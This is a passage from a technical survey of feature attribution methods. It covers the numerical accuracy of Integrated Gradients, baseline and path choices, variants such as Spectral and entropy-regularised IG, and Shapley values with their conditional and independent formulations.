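On this network, even 128 evenly spaced steps miss the 5% target, and choosing where to place the steps helps only when there are few of them. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) similarly uses small steps where the output changes quickly and large ones elsewhere. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses adaptive sampling for a variant of the method, but reports that adaptive sampling makes little difference to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

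Individual credits can be wrong even when the gap is small, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total. For example, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the function F = ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₂) has exact credits of 1 and 1. Five steps give 1.2 and 0.8, so each credit is off by 20%, but the total is still 2, which equals the change in F. Swain and Singhi note more generally that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error.

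The problem also occurs in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute Integrated Gradients exactly for networks made of piecewise-linear parts such as ReLUs. Their algorithm finds every point where the line crosses from one linear region into the next. The gradient is constant between crossings, so it only has to be computed once per stretch. For three networks trained on small photographs, they compared the exact credits with approximate ones, computed using as many steps as were needed to pass the completeness check. The approximate credits had average errors of 25%, 24% and 45%.

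That result is troubling for anyone who relies on the check alone, but fixing the problem takes little computation. The exact method needed about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image. The endpoint rules needed only about 140 to 280 on average to get within 5% of the exact credits, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two ends of the line half weight, needed about 90 on two of the networks and 220 on the third, but it was less accurate than the endpoint rules on some images.

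Software now tends to use better rules than the 2017 sum. Xplique's *integrated gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule. Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, defaults to 50 steps of Gauss–Legendre quadrature in its *Integrated Gradients*, which sets both the positions and the weights of the points. With m points, Gauss–Legendre is exact whenever the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact.

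ReLU networks lose that exactness because their gradients jump, and a function with a jump is not a polynomial. Captum reproduces the credits of 1.5 and −0.5 with a gap of about 0.00001, but this example favors the method because the jump lies in the middle of the line and the points are symmetric around it. For network B at (5, 2), the jump comes a third of the way along the line, and the exact credits are 3.3333 and −1.3333. With 100 steps, Captum computes 3.3428 and −1.3371, an error of about 0.3%, which is still accurate enough for nearly any purpose.

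Increasing the number of steps and seeing whether the individual credits change is a better check than completeness. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for a related method that credits routes through a network. The gap in the total was already below 1% at the first setting, 8 steps. By 64 steps, the individual contributions differed from their values at 512 steps by less than 1% of a typical contribution.

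### Probability or logit

A classifier's last layer produces one number z for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

y_c = e^(z_c) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

F can be either the logit or the probability of a class, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose a model has only two classes, "number" and "date", and both logits start at 0. Word A raises both logits by 2, and word B raises only the "number" logit, by 1. If F is the "number" logit, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If F is the probability of "number", A gets 0 because it raises both logits equally, and B gets the full rise from 0.50 to 0.73.

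Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommend applying Integrated Gradients to probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input, so two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities and very different logit gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses the same fact to show that one can change logit gradients arbitrarily without affecting the network's loss. Lerma and Lucas slightly overstate their case when they say that Integrated Gradients *cannot* use logits. A logit is also a function of the input, and its attributions satisfy the axioms, although training does not uniquely determine that function.

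The usual argument for explaining logits rather than probabilities is that logits avoid the saturation of the softmax (*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, 2026). When a probability is close to 1, its gradient almost vanishes. This is a strong argument against using a single gradient of the probability, but a weak one for Integrated Gradients, because its straight-line path also passes through points where the probability is still rising. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some empirical support for logits. It found that explaining them located the relevant image regions better, including for integration-based methods.

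The probability seems the better default for explaining why the network gave one answer rather than the others. If there is one obvious rival, the difference between the two logits is also a good score, because anything added to both logits cancels and the difference doesn't saturate as a softmax probability can.

### From embedding dimensions to words

Gradients can't be computed with respect to a word, because no input lies halfway between no word and a word such as "many". The network first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Integrated Gradients then integrates the gradients along a path from a baseline embedding, often all zeros, to the word's embedding, and assigns a credit to each number in the list.

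A word's credit is the sum of the credits of its embedding dimensions. If a word had three dimensions with credits 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05, it would get 0.25. Adding credits within groups doesn't change the overall total, so completeness still holds, as Feng and colleagues note for the features of a node in a graph. The axes of the embedding space usually have no meaning of their own, and changing them can change the separate credits but not their sum.

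People combine the red, green and blue credits of a pixel in the same way. Some heat maps use absolute values instead, which would give the word 0.45 in the example. That can be reasonable for showing where a network is sensitive, but the credits no longer add up to the output, and evidence against the prediction looks like evidence for it.

### Where the method breaks down

Integrated Gradients needs gradients, so it can't explain a decision tree, or a network that a company offers only as a service returning answers.

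Integrated Gradients can also be undefined for a continuous function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The line between them runs along the diagonal, where the two inputs are equal and neither partial derivative exists, so the integral has no value. The 2017 completeness theorem requires differentiability almost everywhere, and max meets that condition on the plane as a whole, but the entire line lies in the set of points where max is not differentiable.

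Software still returns numbers where the gradient is undefined, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If the ReLU's gradient at 0 is set to 0, writing max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. Implementation invariance therefore fails in the case that the theory leaves out. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation to it, gives each input ½. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that when the line avoids such creases almost everywhere, the softplus credits converge to the ordinary ones as the approximation gets sharper.

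Near a crease, the credits exist but are unstable. For max(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 0.99) gives all the credit to x₁, while (0.99, 1) gives it all to x₂. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) identify classes of functions for which a small change in the input has only a limited effect on the credits.

A more common complaint is noise, meaning credit scattered across background pixels. Some of it comes from stretches of the line where the output is flat. By completeness, the credits from such a stretch add up to zero, but individual pixels can still receive credit, such as +0.1 for one and −0.1 for another. If an image becomes recognisable at 10% brightness, the output may be flat for most of the line. Using more steps removes the numerical error but not this noise, because the exact integral also includes the flat stretch. *Guided Integrated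 Gradients* (2021) addresses the noise by replacing the straight line with a path that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

### One pass for networks without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, input times gradient equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so one pass is enough. Hesse and colleagues proved this from the scaling property F(ax) = aF(x) for every positive a. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives a × ∂F/∂xᵢ(ax) = a × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x). Cancel the a, and the gradient at every point on the line equals the gradient at the input. The average is then that same gradient, and

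IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

The proof also covers networks with max pooling. ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂) outputs 5 at (1, 1) and has gradients 2 and 3. With a zero baseline, each credit is the input times its gradient, so the credits are also 2 and 3. If scaling the inputs by a factor a multiplies the output by aᵏ, each credit is that product divided by k.

Hesse and colleagues trained three standard image classifiers with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered how often the right label was among the top five predictions from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. Input times gradient differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average in the ordinary networks, but by at most 1.2% in the networks without biases, which they attributed to numerical error in Integrated Gradients.

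The shortcut requires a zero baseline, which is grey rather than black if the network's preprocessing subtracts the average colour. The score must be a logit, because softmax doesn't scale in proportion to its input, and the network can't use common components such as sigmoids. Feng and colleagues allow any baseline by restricting the network differently. In their networks for graphs, such as molecules, they replace each ReLU with a quadratic function, which makes the logit a polynomial in the input. With L such layers, 2^(L−1) Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral, so three layers need four gradients. The number doubles with each further layer, and they kept their networks fairly shallow.

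## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and a route from the baseline to the input, and changing either one can change the credits completely. Take a toy image classifier with two pixels, one on a dark object and one on the bright background behind it. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the score is F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is the background pixel and x₂ the object pixel. The photograph (1, 0) scores 1. Three plain baselines give three different explanations of that score:

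| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Credit for the background | Credit for the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a black baseline, the object pixel gets no credit because the formula multiplies its average gradient, −1, by x₂ − x₂′ = 0. The same is true of any black pixel, however much the network's output depends on it.

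*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives two examples of this problem. In the first, a real classifier correctly recognised a killer whale, but the heat map left out the black parts of the animal. The second is a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk from test results, with a baseline that sets every result to zero. A patient whose blood sugar was zero would be in mortal danger, yet blood sugar would get no credit for the high risk score.

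### When an input counts as empty

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two criteria for a baseline in 2017. Its score should be close to zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself and the user can ignore the baseline. It should also contain no signal, because an input that contains signal can still score zero. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can make the network give "elephant" a score of zero. If that altered photograph is the baseline for a picture of an elephant, some of the credits will reflect the microscope and the alteration.

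Black images meet both criteria in their object classifier. They noted that an image of random noise also contains no signal, but thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges. In the toy classifier, black, white and grey images all score 0 and contain no object, so the criteria don't determine which one to use as the baseline.

A network may also confidently assign a class to an image that looks empty to a person. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a classifier images made up entirely of common fill-ins, and it did this for most of them. Checking that the baseline's score for the explained class is near zero can easily miss this problem. If a classifier with 1,000 classes confidently predicts "matchstick" for a black image, it gives "elephant" a score near zero, so the image passes the check for "elephant". The credits for "elephant" then partly explain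 why the network stopped predicting "matchstick".

Picard and colleagues want the network to give every class nearly the same logit on an empty image. They constructed such images by optimising the pixels until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer were close to zero. They meant these images for testing attributions. Using them as baselines for Integrated Gradients would break implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function can have different hidden activations, and so could end up with different baselines and different attributions.

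### Blurred, noisy and averaged baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to a solid colour, using the image classifier Inception V4, photographs from the ImageNet collection and 500 steps per attribution. They mostly judged the heat maps by eye, and described quantitative evaluation as a difficult problem. Each alternative makes its own assumption about what a missing pixel looks like:

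- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its real one. No pixel matches its baseline, so none gets zero automatically. But the result resembles a photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the picture.
- A blurred copy assumes that the information is in the detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring, so smooth surfaces tend to get little credit and edges a lot.
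- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value. Some values will happen to fall close to the real ones, and those pixels get almost no credit.
- Gaussian noise centred on the photograph works similarly but stays closer to the picture. With enough noise, it becomes uniform noise.

Averaging over many random baselines removes the accidents of any single one. Erion and colleagues turned this into a method called expected gradients, which draws the baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data:

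EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + a(x − x′))]

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and positions a drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Software draws a new baseline and a new position for every gradient, so 200 gradients can cover 200 baselines with the computation usually needed for one attribution. The exact credits add up to F(x) minus the average score of the baselines. In the toy classifier, drawing black and white equally often gives each pixel a credit of 0.5.

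Expected gradients treats a missing feature as one that could have taken any typical value. That suits the blood sugar example, because it compares the patient with other patients instead of with an impossible one. But the user has to choose a distribution, as with Shapley values. With photographs, the points on each line are blends of two pictures, and the network never saw such blends in training. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

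Using the mean training image as a single baseline differs from averaging over many training images as baselines, because a network's score for the mean image generally differs from its mean score over the images. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain networks that detect tumours in microscope slides. They divide each slide into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. They found that the dataset mean often favoured the more common class, that a list of zeros could have an unintended meaning, and that a random sample might come from the same class as the slide. They therefore compare tumour slides with patches from healthy ones.

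This is a good choice for finding what distinguishes this slide from healthy tissue. Their method also changes the function being explained, from a class score to the squared distance between the logits at the input and at the baseline. The credits add up to that distance, which is never negative, so a user can no longer tell from their total whether the evidence favoured a tumour. Because of the squaring, the method also no longer satisfies linearity.

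No baseline in these comparisons is best in every case. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested twelve baselines with their variant of integrated gradients on two image classifiers. Replacing black with uniform noise reduced the overlap between heat map and object by 31% on EVA-02, but uniform noise gave the best overlap of all twelve on ResNet101. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the baseline and the path with any heat map, which seems like the least they should do.

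### Baselines for text

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that, unlike a black image, a zero embedding is not a valid input. In their translation system, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers, so the baseline was an empty sentence of the same length.

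A padding token is the most obvious alternative. Software adds these tokens to short texts to make all texts in a batch the same length, and usually sets the network to skip them. If the network doesn't skip them in the baseline, it processes an embedding that training may never have adjusted. Some software fixes the padding embedding at zero, which makes this baseline the same as the zero embedding.

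A mask token is a more typical input for networks such as BERT, which are trained to predict masked words from the words around them. But it represents a hidden word, not the absence of one. Most models that generate text from left to right have no mask token. With any baseline token, the points between its embedding and a real word's embedding don't correspond to any word, so a valid baseline doesn't make the whole path valid. If a word ranks high with one of these baselines and low with another, its rank is weak evidence about the network.

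### Routes other than the straight line

A path method can use any smooth route γ(a) = (γ₁(a), …, γₙ(a)) that starts at the baseline, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the input, γ(1) = x. The credit for feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(a)) × γᵢ′(a) da

where γᵢ′(a) is the speed at which feature i changes at that point of the route. On a straight line this speed is always xᵢ − xᵢ′, which gives back Integrated Gradients. Completeness follows from the chain rule as before, whatever the route.

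The choice of path can change how the score is divided among the features. In the toy question classifier, 0.9 × ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4), the straight line gives 0.36 to "how" and 0.54 to "many". If the path instead raises "how" from 0 to 1 before raising "many", the score stays at 0 during the first stage and rises to 0.9 during the second, so "many" gets all 0.9. Reversing the order gives all 0.9 to "how".

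Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is simple and treats symmetric features alike. Later researchers mostly looked for paths that produce less noise. In 2020, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Fine detail therefore enters last, rather than from the first step as it does on a straight line from a black baseline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, found that Blur IG's heat maps tend to follow the outline of the object.

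Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. On a photograph of a flower pot in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, this left less noise outside the pot. The method must recompute the gradients after each step to choose the next pixels, so a graphics processor can't compute the steps in parallel. Myana and colleagues object that avoiding large gradients also discards informative ones.

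IG2, from 2024, does nearly the opposite. It builds the path in small steps that follow steep gradients, to avoid saturation. Its results varied widely in tests by Kim and colleagues. On the DiffID score, where higher is better, it got 0.305 against 0.240 for ordinary Integrated Gradients with the classifier VGG16 on ImageNet, but 0.019 against 0.177 with ResNet18 on photographs of flowers.

DiffID measures how well a heat map ranks pixels. One run adds pixels to an image in order of credit, and another removes them in the same order. The score is the network's average confidence in the first run minus its average confidence in the second, so higher is better. Such scores are imperfect because the ranking of methods can change depending on what replaces the missing pixels.

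Manifold paths address a different concern, that a half-bright photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. They use a second network, trained to generate realistic images from short codes, and move through the space of codes. Enhanced IG takes a straight line through this space, while Manifold IG takes a shortest curve that follows its geometry. The credits therefore also depend on the second network. If it reproduces the photograph only approximately, the path ends at the wrong image and the credits add up to the wrong total. Kim and colleagues' tests showed little improvement from the added complexity. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the two methods scored 0.150 and 0.160 on DiffID, against 0.159 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

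All these methods use only the network's function and its gradients, so they satisfy implementation invariance and Sensitivity(b). They also satisfy linearity if the route is the same for every network, as in Blur IG and the two manifold methods. Guided IG and IG2 instead compute the route from the gradients of the network they explain. The average of two networks generally has a different route from either of them, so its credits need not be the average of theirs.

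### Spectral IG

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, also adds coarse structure before fine detail, but it doesn't blur anything. It applies singular value decomposition to the difference between the photograph and the baseline, separately for each colour. This technique writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and ranks the patterns by size. The route is

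γ(a) = x′ + Σₖ φₖ(a) σₖuₖvₖᵀ

where σₖ is the size of pattern k, uₖ and vₖ are its column and row, and φₖ(a) rises from 0 to 1 as the pattern fades in. The largest pattern starts at a = 0. Pattern k starts at (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁), so smaller patterns start later, and each takes a time ω to fade in. With ω = 1 all patterns fade in together and the route is the straight line. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4.

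On ImageNet, Spectral IG had the highest DiffID score of the ten methods they compared for all three classifiers:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The method took only about 16% longer than Integrated Gradients. On a test that involves no altered images, the pixel with the most credit fell on the labelled object 67% of the time, compared with 65% for Blur IG and 58% for Integrated Gradients. But Blur IG did better with ResNet18 on photographs of pets and flowers.

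The most revealing result is in an appendix, where Kim and colleagues varied the baseline for 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18:

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, but only 0.01 higher with a blurred one. With a mean-colour baseline, Guided IG scores highest. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path can therefore be obtained by keeping the straight-line path and replacing the black baseline. Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that Spectral IG is robust to the choice of baseline, which is also true.

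The method is less robust to changes in ω. On the pet photographs with ResNet18, raising ω from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.518 to 0.363, below the 0.379 of Integrated Gradients. The idea does not carry over to text, where the largest patterns in a grid of word embeddings are not necessarily the most meaningful. With ω = 0.4, Spectral IG did worse than Integrated Gradients in three of four tests on text classifiers.

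Spectral IG's path depends only on the image and the baseline, so the method keeps completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. Kim and colleagues also prove a form of symmetry. If rotating an image by a quarter turn or reflecting it never changes the network's output, the heat map rotates or reflects with the image. Spectral IG violates the stronger symmetry axiom of 2017, which covers any two interchangeable features. For example, an image might have four pixels, with brightness 1 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, a black baseline, and a score equal to the product of the top two pixels. The top pixels have equal values and play the same role, so Integrated Gradients gives them 0.5 each. Spectral IG gives the left one 0.72 and the right one 0.28, because the bottom row affects how fast each of them brightens along the path. The right pixel also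 reaches a brightness of about 1.16 along the path, which is above the value for white, 1.

### Changing the weights instead of the route

Two other methods usually keep the straight line and change how they divide the credit at each step. Between one point on the line and the next, the output changes by some amount δF. Integrated Gradients divides δF in proportion to each feature's gradient times its change. IDGI, from 2023, divides it in proportion to the squared gradient, gᵢ². Entropy-regularised IG, which Myana and colleagues published in November 2026, gives feature i the share

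wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads credit among features. A high τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a low τ gives almost all the credit to the features with the largest gradients. Myana and colleagues derive the formula by finding the most even shares that still put a required amount of weight on sensitive features. They want stable attributions because tiny changes to an image can rearrange a heat map without changing the prediction. They found that τ = 3 worked well for several networks.

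In both methods the shares at each step add up to 1, so the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′) for any number of steps, even one. A user can therefore no longer check the total to find out whether there were enough steps.

The shares also ignore how much each feature changed, and this has odd effects even on a linear model. Take F = x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, entirely because of x₁:

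| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised IG, τ = 3 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Both methods give most of the credit to x₂, which did not change. They also violate linearity. Explaining x₁ and 2x₂ separately and adding the results gives x₁ a credit of 1 with IDGI and 0.41 with entropy-regularised IG, whereas explaining the sum directly gives 0.20 and 0.23. Completeness no longer implies Sensitivity(a), because that argument relies on unchanged features getting zero credit. Entropy-regularised IG also violates Sensitivity(b), because it gives x₃ nonzero credit. Both methods still satisfy implementation invariance.

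One advantage of ignoring the size of the change is that black pixels can get credit against a black baseline. Ignoring it may also be why solid-colour baselines gave similar results to black in Myana and colleagues' test of twelve baselines.

In a comparison with five other methods on six ImageNet classifiers, entropy-regularised IG led the best competitor by an average of only 0.44% on scores based on adding or removing pixels. On three measures of how well a heat map matches the outline of the object, its lead over the next-best method averaged about 28%. On ResNet101, the overlap between heat map and object was 0.162 for entropy-regularised IG, 0.129 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and 0.078 for Integrated Gradients. IDGI was the best method on ResNet101 at choosing which pixels to add first, but its overlap was 0.021, the lowest of all six.

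The reported 47-fold average improvement in stability across eleven networks overstates the gain, because two of the three stability scores measure the absolute change in the credits and so favour methods that spread small credits over every pixel. A heat map that gave all pixels equal credit would be extremely stable but useless. The third score corrects for the size of the credits. On ResNet101 it was 1.1 for entropy-regularised IG and 12.5 for the next-best method (lower is better), so much of the gain there is real. But on one of the five networks for pet photographs, entropy-regularised IG was the least stable method by this measure.

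Myana and colleagues also tested a version that gives each share the sign of the feature's gradient. On ResNet101, the heat map's overlap with the object rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the score for adding pixels fell from 0.489 to 0.311. The same happened on the other five ImageNet networks. A user who picks a variant by how well its heat maps outline objects may therefore choose one that is worse at finding the pixels the network responds to.

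## How Shapley values assign credit

Integrated Gradients follows a single straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values average over many paths, each of which changes the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. Computing them requires only the model's outputs, so they also work for models that Integrated Gradients can't handle, such as decision trees.

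Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide what they earn together. A game is a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to every set S of players. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the average amount by which their arrival raises the payoff, over all orders in which the players could arrive. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

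The toy question classifier gives "how many townships" a score of 0.9 and gives 0 to any question without both "how" and "many". Its three words can arrive in 3! = 6 orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit for "how" | Credit for "many" | Credit for "townships" |
|---|---|---|---|
| how, many, townships | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| how, townships, many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| many, how, townships | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| many, townships, how | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
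| townships, how, many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| townships, many, how | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of features, and the sum is over every set S of features that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Only "how" comes before "many" in 1/6 of the orders, and both other words come before it in 1/3. "Many" adds 0.9 in those cases and nothing otherwise, so its credit is (1/6 + 1/3) × 0.9 = 0.45.

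Shapley proved that, for a given game, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, dummy, symmetry and additivity together. The first three are completeness, Sensitivity(b) and symmetry preservation, applied to the payoff v instead of the model's output. Additivity is linearity for sums, meaning that a player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each.

Efficiency is easy to see in the table. The steps in each row add up to 0.9, so the averages do too.

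### Many routes instead of one

If absent features take their baseline values, each order of adding the features traces a path along the edges of a box, from the baseline at one corner to the input at the opposite corner. Only one feature changes along each edge, so that feature gets credit for the whole change in output. The Shapley value averages each feature's credit over all n! paths, while Integrated Gradients (IG) follows the diagonal.

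*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) connects Shapley values to IG by dividing each feature's change into m small steps and treating each step as a separate player. As m grows, the random paths concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the Shapley credits approach those of IG.

With ordinary features the two can disagree completely. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0):

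- Shapley: if x₁ goes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ then raises it to 1. If x₂ goes first, x₁ makes the difference. Each gets ½.
- IG: the points on the line are (a, 3a), where the minimum is always x₁. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, but the two suit different questions. Suppose a bakery has flour for one loaf and yeast for three. IG credits the flour, because it limits production as both supplies grow in proportion. Shapley values treat each ingredient as either fully there or missing, and they credit both because the bakery can't make bread without both. Treating inputs as present or missing is natural for words and categories, while scaling them in proportion is natural for quantities such as brightness.

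(Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley credits of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5, 1). By their own definition each input gets ½, because the minimum is 0 until both inputs are on.)

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods give the same attributions for sums of one-feature functions and for plain products such as x₁x₂x₃. The attributions differ for x₁x₂². When the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), baseline Shapley assigns ½ to each feature, while integrated gradients assigns ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. The researchers found modest differences in simulations with small ReLU networks, and they recommend Shapley values for tabular data mainly because the method also works on tree-based models.

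Routes along the edges of the box pass through inputs that combine some features of the real example with some of the baseline, and these mixtures may resemble nothing in the training data. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, varied how much data was missing and found Shapley credits less consistent than those from a straight line. They argue that the straight line almost always passes closer to the training data.

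### What an absent feature means

A bakery can run without yeast, but most models can't run without a value for every feature. Someone has to decide what v(S) is when some features are absent, and there are three common choices:

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). Absent features take fixed baseline values.
- Independent draws: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Absent features take the values of random examples from the data, whatever the present features are. The credits are the baseline version's credits averaged over many baselines.
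- Conditional draws: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Absent features take the values of examples that match the present ones.

The two kinds of draws agree in general only if the features are independent of each other, as Sarpong and Commey point out. A lending model shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to applicants with a high income and 0 to everyone else, and never uses the postcode. Half of the people in the data have a high income, half live in a rich area, and the two match for 90% of people. The credits for an applicant with a high income and a rich postcode are:

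| Absent features | v with only the postcode present | Credit for postcode | Credit for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (poor area, low income) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent draws | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional draws | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the conditional version, adding a wealthy postcode first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, because most people there have high incomes. Adding it second, after income, doesn't change the expected score. The postcode therefore gets an average credit of 0.2, even though the model ignores it.

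The main point of *The Many Shapley Values* is that Shapley's proof singles out one way of dividing a payoff only after someone has chosen v. The dummy axiom guarantees zero credit only for features that never change v, and a feature can change the conditional v without ever changing the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Shapley values computed with the conditional v also gave credit to the other seven. Someone using these values to check that a lender ignores postcodes could wrongly conclude that it uses them.

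Sparse data makes the conditional version worse. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, any single feature identifies the applicant. Whichever feature is added first then gets the whole difference, so all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data has this effect. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the credits then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

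If a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, which it never sees, conditional credits can reveal the connection, while credits based on independent draws can't. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two a catch-22, because conditional draws require a model of how all the features relate to each other and independent draws create impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is the product of the first two, replacing it alone almost always breaks that relationship. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic mixtures, so the explanations made the models look fair.

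Conditional credits also change when someone adds a redundant column, even though every prediction stays the same. Let f = AB, where A and B are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1. When both are 1, each gets a credit of 0.375. If C, an exact copy of B, is added as a third feature, A gets 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each.

Baselines or independent draws seem the better default for debugging, where the goal is to learn what the model computes. Readers can't tell from a method's name alone which version someone has used. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for machine learning. It defines SHAP values with conditional draws, but its general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, approximates those values with independent draws, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

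### Cutting the cost

An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, which is 65,536 subsets for 16 features and more than 10³⁰ for 101. When v is estimated from random draws, each value is an average over perhaps 50 model calls.

Permutation sampling picks a few orders at random, switches the features on in each order and averages the results. One order takes about n evaluations of v. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a 100 × 100 pixel image would take about 10,000 evaluations, far more than the gradient computations IG needs.

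KernelSHAP gets more out of each evaluation by turning the problem into a regression. It fits a linear model g(S) = v(∅) + Σ φᵢ, with the sum over the features in S, to the values v(S). The fit must be exact for the empty and the full set, and every other set of size s gets the weight

w(s) = 1 / [s (n − s) × C(n, s)]

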